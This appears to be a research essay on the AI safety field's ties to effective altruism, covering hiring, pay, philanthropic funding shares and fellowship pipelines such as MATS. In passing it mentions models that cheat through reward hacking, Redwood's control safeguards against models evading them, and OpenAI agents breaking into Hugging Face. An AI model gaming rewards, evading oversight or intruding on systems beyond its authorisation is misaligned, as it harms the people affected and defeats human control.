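People have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, which hired Dylan Scandinaro as its head of preparedness in February 2026. The companies now recruit heavily from one another, from universities and from general software engineering. Some still use older channels as well. In February 2025, DeepMind's safety team advertised vacancies on the Alignment Forum, which grew out of the rationalist community. Candidates have to show that they can program and do research. Anthropic also asks applicants why they want to work there, which gives it some sense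 of their motives, but they can answer without having had any contact with effective altruism.

### Pay and status

William MacAskill wrote in 2025 that some technical safety jobs start at around $1 million a year, including equity. The entire field had $1.75 million in 2014, by AI Impacts' count, which is less than two of those jobs pay in a year.

Other figures make MacAskill's figure plausible for the best-paid jobs. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 plus equity. In its headline, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost of each Anthropic employee at more than $100,000 a month, or at least $1.2 million a year. This is an average across all kinds of staff, presumably raised by shares that had gained value, so it isn't a guide to what a new safety researcher would earn. By comparison, all but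 the most senior posts at Britain's institute pay less than a fifth of MacAskill's figure.

Shares have made some employees far richer than their salaries could. Huxiu's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026) repeats an investment platform's estimate that about 600 people at Anthropic own stock worth over $100 million each and more than 5,000 are millionaires. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. What they might do with this wealth matters a great deal to charities, including those that fund AI safety.

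A decade ago, machine-learning researchers who chose to work on safety usually gave up money and some professional respect. Most who made that choice already believed the problem was unusually important. Effective altruism was one of the few communities that taught this belief, so it supplied both researchers and their motive for doing the work.

That trade-off has largely disappeared. Lena, the robotics researcher who got interested in reward hacking by accident, might have two offers from the same company at similar pay, one to make its models better at coding and one to find out why they cheat. Even if she has no view about future generations, she can take the safety job because she likes the puzzle. The job would also let her study models that no university could afford to train, in a subject on which Turing Award winners now give speeches.

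Afra has seen something similar in research more widely. She told TMTPost that a young Stanford graduate looking at AI alignment will find plenty of research jobs, good salaries and funders who mostly let people choose their own direction. Nobody asks the graduate to change their beliefs. Other research institutes have less money and offer less freedom. She had come across traditional Washington think tanks that struggled to hire AI policy analysts because the most able young people had gone to EA-funded groups.

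All this weakens the case that safety teams need to hire effective altruists. 80,000 Hours tests how much a person adds in a job by asking who would otherwise do the work. By that test, an effective altruist who beats 49 other qualified applicants to a $1 million job adds much less than one who once took an obscure job at $50,000.

The conclusion doesn't apply to governments and non-profits, which can't match company pay. People willing to work for them at a quarter of what they could earn elsewhere may be more valuable to them now than before the boom.

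Anthropic says in its share-offering documents that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research. If that continues, companies will need fewer people to run experiments and depend more on those who decide which are worth running.

### Staff hired for skill alone

Good pay might not be enough for that last task. A company decides what its safety team works on, and it has commercial reasons to prefer problems that upset customers this year, such as chatbots that give offensive answers or leak private data. A talented researcher with no independent opinion about which dangers matter will probably work on whatever their manager suggests. Equity adds to the pressure, because an employee who persuades the company to delay a product may lower the value of their own shares.

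The revolt at OpenAI in 2023 fits this account. Employees were about to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. But many of them also admired him, and the board had given them almost no explanation, so it is unclear from their letter how much the money mattered.

Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its original vision. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Huxiu reports a voluntary departure rate of only 1%, which could mean that employees believe in the mission, are waiting for their shares, or both.

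Resignations show that some people put their own judgement first. Kokotajlo, who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an EA organisation, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the equity. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, two months before his shares vested, according to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). Coxon trained new models and did not work on a safety team. Goertzel attacks his motives by presenting him as part of an organised EA campaign, but Coxon's ties to the movement are unclear.

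A few well-known departures can't show that effective altruists resist their employers more often than other people do. Public resignations get attention, but outsiders rarely hear about researchers who argue internally for a better test, whether they succeed or give up. A fair comparison would follow safety staff with and without EA ties through similar disputes, and nobody appears to have done that.

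EA ties don't guarantee independence either. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Karnofsky, who had helped write the new version, defended it in public. Mowshowitz interprets the share-offering documents to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. One can reach that position through careful expected-value reasoning, on the grounds that a cautious company that drops out leaves the field to careless ones. But the position also best suits Anthropic's shareholders, and Karnofsky is an employee with stock options. It is very hard for outsiders to distinguish a sincere effective altruist who thinks this way from a colleague who has simply adopted the company's view.

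Influence can also run the other way. Afra has watched very bright people come to care about AI safety because they discussed it every day with colleagues who already did. If that happens inside companies, people hired for their skill may come to care about safety on the job, provided enough of their colleagues already do. Anthropic began with many people who cared about safety, and has since hired about 30 newcomers for every employee it had in mid-2023.

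## Who pays for AI safety work

AI companies pay their own safety staff and governments fund their institutes, but most other people in the field depend on grants. Most of this money comes from one EA-linked funder, Coefficient Giving. AI safety has therefore separated from effective altruism much less in its funding than in its staffing. Donations from Anthropic's staff could bring the two closer again.

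### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving started in 2011 as GiveWell Labs and later became Open Philanthropy. When it took its present name in November 2025, it began offering free advice to anyone with a large sum to donate, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

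The public figures for its AI safety spending cover different things, so they don't form a clean annual series.

| Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2024 | $336 million | All AI safety grants, about 12% of the funder's giving |
| 2023 | $46 million | All AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical research only |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical research only |
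| 2025 | about $400 million | Published grants from two funds that cover AI |
| 2026 | about $1 billion | Expected AI grants from Good Ventures' money |

The first two figures come from a LessWrong overview quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. The technical figures come from the funder's letter. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, added up the published grants for 2025. The estimate for 2026 comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post that a Coefficient grantmaker wrote in May.

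The $400 million figure is probably too low. The bulletin found 226 published grants in the two funds, but Coefficient's technical team alone made more than 200 that year. Unless almost no grants went to policy or training, many are missing from the list. Even so, the published AI grants for 2025 exceed the total for the previous eight years.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it was too slow to expand technical work after better AI models had made safety experiments more useful. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been making grants for this work.

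Coefficient's most awkward early grant was to OpenAI, which Scribner notes reportedly received $30 million from it in 2017. That was more than four times AI Impacts' estimate of the entire field's spending in 2016. A commenter under the recruitment post thought the grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and wanted Coefficient to publicly examine what had gone wrong. OpenAI's founding backers had already announced $1 billion in pledges, so the grant probably mattered more for the influence that came with Karnofsky's board seat than for the research it funded.

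Recent grants have mostly gone to smaller organisations. Redwood Research, which develops safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them, received $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). FAR.AI, a technical research nonprofit, received $28.7 million over three years (Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank on AI standards and international governance, received $11.5 million over two years (Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*). Universities have also received grants. Open Philanthropy recorded $3.6 million for research on AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

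The Redwood grant is the best evidence here that EA-linked money still pays for work others neglect. Redwood works on control, the subject of two of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at large conferences. Coefficient credits Redwood with pioneering the subject and notes that Britain's AI Security Institute now also works on it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the breach. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Berger has an interest in saying so, but universities and companies had shown little sign of starting such an organisation.

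Much of the other technical money pays for tests. According to an analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million in technical grants then on record for 2024. Coefficient, for example, has funded Cybench, which a Stanford group built to measure how well models can hack. Developers and government institutes use it before a model's release. They would have needed a test like this anyway, so the grant probably only sped up its development.

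### Other donors, governments and companies

The bulletin lists ten other funders. It describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and some money appears twice because one fund gives to another.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
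| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Five smaller funds | 19 | 43 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |

Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, have EA roots. Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is closer to the rationalists. The fund gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, so the bulletin's figure for the fund is a little high.

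Only two of the funders are clearly outside these circles. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences, which made 27 safety grants to academics in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The $250 million in the table is the bulletin's estimate for "AI resilience", which covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety, so a narrower definition of AI safety would give a smaller number.

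Older foundations have given much less. The Packard Foundation, for example, gave $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 for meetings between leading scientists from different countries (Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

Some government money goes to outside researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined existing partners including Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds high-risk research, has a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute.

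The US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe learning systems in 2023, and shared the cost with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A researcher might never learn that part of their government grant came from a donor linked to effective altruism.

### The EA-linked share

According to the bulletin's figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of AI safety philanthropy in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. If every listed funder except Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation is counted as EA-linked, the EA-linked share is 98% for 2025 and 85% for 2026. Reclassifying Tallinn's fund and Lightcone Commons, a new fund from the people who run LessWrong, as not EA-linked lowers the 2026 share only to 82%.

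The EA-linked share of AI safety philanthropy has fallen from 98% almost entirely because of the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from OpenAI. Without the foundation, the share would be about 99% in 2026.

The share of all spending is lower, because companies and governments pay for a lot of safety work. If each costs $1 million a year, including equity, the 373 safety staff that Olson counted at four leading AI companies cost $373 million a year. The British institute's funding is about $100 million a year if spread over five years. With the American centre, the British mathematics programme and an allowance for other countries, government spending is roughly $150 million a year.

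| Source of money in 2026 | $ million | Share of philanthropy | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-linked donors | 1,523 | 85% | 66% |
| Other donors | 270 | 15% | 12% |
| Four AI companies | 373 | – | 16% |
| Governments | 150 | – | 6% |

The company figure is the least reliable. It leaves out computing, which can cost more than the salaries of the people who use it. Coefficient Giving also complains that it loses recruits to safety jobs at companies that can pay millions a year. If each safety researcher costs a company $3 million a year in pay and computing, the EA-linked share of all spending drops to 50%.

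The bulletin may also miss donors. In October 2025, Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy had been in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. The bulletin's total for 2025 is only $554 million, even though several large funders had expanded by then. If the true total for 2025 was $750 million and all the missing money came from outside the movement, the EA-linked share of AI safety philanthropy was 73% rather than 98%.

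It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that EA-linked donors fund about half to two-thirds of all AI safety spending in 2026, and a larger share of philanthropic spending. Organisations with EA roots employ 15% or less of the staff on McAleese's list. Both figures can be right because EA-linked donors pay many people who have no other tie to the movement, such as Lena, the robotics researcher whose university has a Coefficient grant.

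This concentration causes practical problems. Coefficient Giving reports that many grantees want no single donor to provide more than half their budget, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. Policy groups also need donors who suit their audience. A conservative group has more influence with conservative donors, and Good Ventures may not want to fund such groups. Coefficient says it can usually find outside donors opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI grant. Coefficient has an interest in saying this because it is looking for donors, but it is also admitting that one couple's preferences leave good projects unfunded.

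### Donations from Anthropic's staff and founders

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 could make these sums look small. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of giving, all in shares whose price changes daily:

- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and the company's matching gifts would add about $53 billion. Both estimates assume a price of $95 a share, compared with $83 at the sale and $87.64 on 23 November.
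- The seven founders have promised 80% of their personal shares, or $112 billion at the sale price. The company's own filing calls these pledges voluntary and revocable.

Little of the employees' money can move before spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts where the donor gets a tax deduction immediately but has no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

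Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. If employees and the company's match provide $76 billion, donors spend a tenth of it each year, and a tenth of that spending goes to AI safety, the field would get $760 million a year. That is about three-quarters of what Coefficient expects to give to AI in 2026. The founders' money and the Public Benefit Fund would add to that total.

These gifts could make the field's funding more EA-linked even as its staff become less so. Anthropic's earliest employees, many of whom came from effective altruism, tend to own the most valuable stakes. The company matches gifts from longer-serving staff three to one and gifts from newer staff one to one. With the match, charities would receive $40 million if an early employee pledged $10 million, and $2 million if a newcomer pledged $1 million.

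Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives some evidence of where early staff might turn for advice. Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell and the co-founder Jack Clark have signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate at least 10% of their income. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, explained in a 2019 post why he identified as an effective altruist. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival companies combined. But they are a tiny part of the workforce, and the conference list doesn't show how much stock they own.

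Donors with EA ties may also prefer other causes. Pollard reports that charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are hoping for the same money, and Berger said at a public discussion in July that he didn't expect Coefficient to dominate the new giving. Anthropic's own recent commitments are mostly outside AI safety in the narrow sense, including $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. The closest to an exception is the $40 million it gave to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

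Larger gifts would also raise doubts about the independence of the groups that receive them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If Anthropic's shares halved, the budgets of groups that check its claims might fall too, perhaps just when the company was most tempted to cut corners. Karnofsky has acknowledged on LessWrong that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the company's potential outside reviewers.

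METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient, which gives it a conflict of interest when it reports on who funds AI safety.

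Groups that want to stop AI development probably have more to fear. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation to serve Anthropic's interests. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues more broadly that the movement is now too close to AI companies and that others should lead. A nonprofit now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares, so they can no longer profit personally from them, but this doesn't address a complaint about whom they fund.

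### The charge that effective altruism funds itself

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruism, judged by its spending, is mainly a way to support an insular group around the technology industry. As evidence, it cites Coefficient's 2025 grants of $840 million, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. It also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests, because nobody has a technical plan for safe AI and a field that includes a $1.5 trillion company can't be neglected.

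The spending figures for 2025 are about right, but may be too low. They come from the EA Grants Database, which collects what funders publish. A reader commenting on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* warned that Coefficient's database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. The gap has probably narrowed, because adding another $490 million would bring the total to $1.3 billion, and Coefficient reports only "over $1 billion".

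But 2025 is a poor guide to the present. In July 2026, four months before the article appeared, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year to $1 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. That is about as much as Coefficient's expected AI grants for the year. GiveWell has close ties to effective altruism, but it passes the money to charities that hand out bed nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A. A movement that mainly paid its own members would not spend that much on helping children in poor countries.

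The charge is more accurate if only the AI grants are counted. The biggest known ones went to organisations that came out of the AI safety community. Kairos, which supports people entering the field, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years, nearly 14 times the grant to MIT. Stanford, Georgetown University and the RAND Corporation, all much older than effective altruism, have also received money. The public records list organisations and purposes but not the affiliations of the people whose salaries are paid, so they can't be used to work out what fraction goes to effective altruists.

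Safety work can also help people outside the small circle that receives the funding. Redwood's staff may well know Coefficient's grantmakers socially, but the investigation at OpenAI was useful to people who have never met either group. Medical research charities also fund a small professional circle, and people don't generally object if the treatments work. Jacobin would need to show that the research is worthless, which it tries to do with its argument about tractability. But the lack of a full plan for safe AI doesn't make the research worthless, because a better test or safeguard can reduce a danger without removing it.

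In its article's argument about neglectedness, Jacobin confuses the value of an AI company with spending on safety. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, about 35 times the $2.3 billion estimated above for the field's spending in 2026. Jacobin still has a point, because AI safety is less neglected than it was. By the movement's own formula, an extra $1 million would have raised safety spending by 57% in 2014 and would raise it by about 0.04% today. The case for further grants now depends on finding neglected problems within AI safety, as Redwood did, rather than on the neglect of the whole subject.

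Its complaint that safety research can make AI more powerful is also fair. Christiano helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI while Open Philanthropy was a donor, and the technique turned language models into commercial products.

Coefficient does not appear to have replied to the article. Berger had accepted part of the criticism in September, when he told Smith that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure" but that many of his staff came from outside the movement. In October, Olvera (2026) defended the AI grants in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, arguing that much of the money goes to narrow technical research. Coefficient's figures partly support this. The $157 million for technical research in 2025 is 39% of the $400 million in published AI grants, and a smaller share of the true total if that list is incomplete.

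The small number of people who choose the grants may be a bigger problem than who receives them. According to the bulletin, Coefficient has 70 staff working on AI safety, who expect to direct about $1 billion in 2026. The May recruitment post predicted that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that money would sit unused without enough grantmakers. The post mentioned four colleagues who had joined early in their careers and directed large sums within 18 months, and a reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

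## How people enter the field

EA-linked donors also pay for much of the training that brings people into AI safety. Around 2018, most newcomers encountered effective altruism or the rationalist community before they considered working on AI. Today someone can discover AI safety through a YouTube video and reach a job in the field through courses and fellowships that don't require any interest in effective altruism. But effective altruists started several of the best-known programmes. Whether EA is now one of many routes into the field therefore depends on whether one considers the programmes' founders, funders or participants.

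### The usual route in 2018 and 2026

A talent pipeline is the sequence of courses, fellowships and contacts that lead people to jobs in a field. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a guide for people who recruit for AI safety, maps the current pipeline from first contact to first job. The pipeline was much smaller in 2018.

| Stage | Around 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | LessWrong, Bostrom's book, an EA group or 80,000 Hours | The same, plus YouTube, podcasts, news, films, protests and AI safety student groups |
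| Introduction | Reading lists and conversations with researchers | Organised courses, such as BlueDot's |
| Training | A doctorate in machine learning, an internship or a short camp | One or more mentored fellowships, or a doctorate |
| First job | A few institutes and the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI | Companies, government institutes and many non-profits |

In 2018 the best-known careers guide was 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in Oxford in 2011. Its advice started with cause prioritisation, so readers who ended up in AI safety had usually learned some effective altruism on the way. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, because its leaders thought AGI could arrive within a few years. It kept its older material on other causes online. By October, one of its AI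 videos had 7 million views, according to a commenter on MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). Viewers can learn that AI is dangerous without working through the comparison of causes that led 80,000 Hours to the subject.

BlueDot's courses grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that organisers of Cambridge's EA group started in 2021. Participants read set texts each week and discuss them in small groups. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports on 61 people who answered an early survey about the course. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and many mentioned further reading or a degree.

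A fellowship usually gives people about three months to work on a project with an experienced researcher. MATS advertised its autumn 2026 programme on an academic mailing list for language research, offering $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS). In its early years, MATS relied on the AI safety community to reach senior researchers, but doubted that the community was reaching them well.

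Many people skip stages or take them in a different order. One commenter on the guide to talent pipelines worked for a traditional grantmaker and had been vaguely aware of EA and AI safety for years, but became serious about AI safety only after seeing a Coefficient Giving job advertisement on LinkedIn. A college classmate who worked at Coefficient sent links to 80,000 Hours and other career advice. Coefficient rejected the application, and the commenter took a BlueDot course to be better prepared next time. The commenter entered the field through a job advertisement and a former classmate, but the employer, the classmate and the advice were all connected to effective altruism.

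Doctorates used to be the main form of training, but few supervisors could have introduced a student to the subject. When Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers in the early 2020s, only 39% had heard of AI alignment. People now also enter doctorates from fellowships. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, says that some have started doctorates at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL and the Max Planck institutes. Others go from doctorates into fellowships. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), the share of MATS applicants educated to doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts. It then fell to 8% in summer 2026, but the education figures for that cohort add up to only 75%, so missing data probably explain much of the drop.

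Companies and governments also hire people who have done none of these programmes. The spring 2026 review of hiring in the field found that nearly half the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills, which very few fellowships teach. It also found that safety organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field but usually want programme managers who already know it. Contacts in the community therefore matter most for jobs with no close equivalent elsewhere.

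### What fellowships select for

The same review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the reviewer's then-unpublished research. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

The most detailed data on selection come from a set of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) produced in May to plan its next cohort. The analyses have no named author and appear to be partly AI-written, but they draw on application forms and mentors' evaluations that only MATS would hold. Some of the written conclusions contradict the tables. For example, the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown according to the text, but fell from 44% to 35% according to the table. The tables are probably more reliable than the text, though they have problems too.

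For summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants. Mentors ranked 189 of them as people they would consider taking, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% (MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* (2026)). Several things about an applicant were associated with being ranked:

- Agreement with MATS about which AI risks matter most. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most and 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least (MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026)).
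- A referee from an AI safety organisation. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had one and 7.2% of the rest (MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026)).
- An earlier application. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers.

The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted whether mentors ranked them. Given one ranked applicant and one unranked, choosing between them by this number would identify the ranked one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing by agreement about risks would identify the ranked one 65% of the time.

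None of these is a direct measure of EA involvement. An applicant could learn to rank risks the way MATS does from an EA group, a BlueDot course or a podcast. Having a referee from a safety organisation shows that the applicant knows someone in the field, and perhaps that they have done relevant work in it. Contacts seem to help, but they may be AI safety contacts with no connection to effective altruism.

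Other recruiters have come closer to measuring EA involvement, with mixed results. One fellowship covering several causes accepted 31 people, 5% of its applicants, and found that how applicants had heard of it made little difference to whether they were accepted. An employer with 492 applicants found that those who had read one of three well-known EA books had 2.8 times the odds of passing the first screening round. This employer asked about the books, so it probably valued having read them, and the result may not apply to a programme like MATS.

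EA ideas can also help applicants who have no other tie to the movement. Lateral, which runs a workshop for people changing careers, advises applicants to learn to reason about risks "in a scope-sensitive manner". This means giving a danger to a million people far more weight than a danger to ten. People from EA groups have probably practiced this already, but anyone can learn it.

There seem to be no good figures on how applicants first heard of AI safety. One commenter on MacAskill's post recalled that in 2022 almost everyone who thought about the subject had heard of it through effective altruism or rationalism. That is one person's impression of a time before most of the recent growth.

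Selection is also rather unreliable. Across three MATS cohorts, applicants' forms explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with how well they did. Many people MATS rejects would probably have done as well as some it accepts. Rejected applicants with friends in the field may be more likely to hear about another programme and try again.

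### Where fellows go afterwards

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey about their careers. MATS (2026) breaks down the answers of 106 of them by the last cohort they attended.

| Cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Received funding since MATS | AI safety organisation | Leading AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 50% |
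| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 45% | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 20% | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 94% | 100% |

Alumni chose whether to answer, and those who had stayed in the field were probably more willing to. The groups are also tiny. In cohort 5.1, one person changing jobs would move a figure by 25 percentage points. Recent cohorts had less time to publish, so their lower publication rates are to be expected.

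The last two columns are hard to believe, and the company column can't be a reliable count of where alumni work. They show 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three-quarters would have to be at both. An Anthropic employee might count as both, but in its own commentary, MATS puts only 50% to 80% or more at safety organisations. After its spring 2024 extension programme, MATS found no clear case of a participant who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so.

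Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a more believable picture because it uses a larger dataset, the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. He estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits, and that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay classified alumni using AI tools and quick personal judgement, and he calls the results directional. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do, so the 80% estimate may be too high.

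Clay's retention rate is hard to reconcile with the number of fellows expected this year. If 2,000 people finish fellowships in 2026 and 80% go on to work in AI safety, the field will need at least 1,600 places for them, but McAleese counted only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. Some people will be counted more than once, because 21.5% of people in Clay's dataset had done more than one fellowship. Others will return to their degrees or already have jobs. Even so, the share who find work in the field will probably fall unless hiring speeds up sharply.

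Fellowships also take credit for people who would have entered the field anyway. MATS tells applicants they should already be familiar with the main arguments about AI risk (MATS). Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has said it focuses more on speeding up people already heading into the field than on converting newcomers. In an earlier alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without pay (MATS).

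Among alumni who said how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. They could apparently choose more than one answer. The last three are all ways of becoming known to employers, which an EA conference could also help a newcomer do in 2018.

### Whether to recruit with effective altruism or with AI risk

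The change in how people enter the field was partly deliberate. Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist community. In a July 2022 memo for a retreat, she proposed that effective altruists who prioritised existential risk should talk more about the risk itself when recruiting, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. She published the memo a year later as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023).

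Her main argument was that people no longer needed the philosophy to see dangerous AI as a priority. When the danger seemed remote, they had to care about unlikely events or distant generations to prioritize it. If it might arrive soon, the warning that "you and your loved ones might literally die" was enough. She asked readers to imagine waking up with no memory of how they had become interested in the subject. Surely, she argued, they would tell people about the danger directly, and would find it odd to start with a theory of how to do the most good.

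Zabel also worried that the EA approach put some people off. It asks them to think in numbers and to care about strangers they feel no attachment to, which some good engineers or officials would find too abstract. And she was uneasy about whether recruiters were being honest when they introduced people to a broad movement but expected many of them to end up working on one cause.

The best evidence against her view came from her own experience. She knew relatively few people working full-time on existential risk who had joined because of the risk alone, and a surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. She wanted recruiters to keep the EA route strong while trying a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years.

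Commenters thought the shift could make the field less able to change priorities. Jelle Donders argued that an effective altruist will work on existential risk for as long as it is the top priority, but that someone recruited only for existential risk won't necessarily move when priorities change. OllieBase suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped teaching their principles and simply told people to donate to effective charities, the movement might have taken much longer to notice AI. Both arguments matter less to someone who is confident that AI will remain the most important problem.

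Funders moved in the direction Zabel proposed. Open Philanthropy renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team to refer to global catastrophic risks instead. By November 2023, Barnes (2023) saw the same change at several EA organisations and mildly opposed it in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*. He thought it might bring in more resources but reduce longtermist work on anything other than catastrophes and weaken the community's habits of reasoning.

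The collapse of FTX and the boom in AI then pushed recruiters much further from the EA route. In October 2025 MacAskill wrote that Zabel's advice might have been right in 2022 but that the change had gone too far. Zabel agreed the same day that "the pendulum has swung too far in the other direction". This was at most a partial reversal, because she had never wanted recruiters to abandon the EA route. She added that many of EA's leading thinkers still held its values but had stopped putting much effort into the movement.

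The worry that too few people join because of the risk alone has probably become less serious. Olvera reports that many people now join because they care about AI, though she gives no figures.

### Student groups

MacAskill's post also described AI safety groups displacing EA groups on university campuses. He gave no count of either and said he didn't know the details of local groups, so the size of the shift is unclear. He thought the shift was probably a mistake, at least to the extent it had happened.

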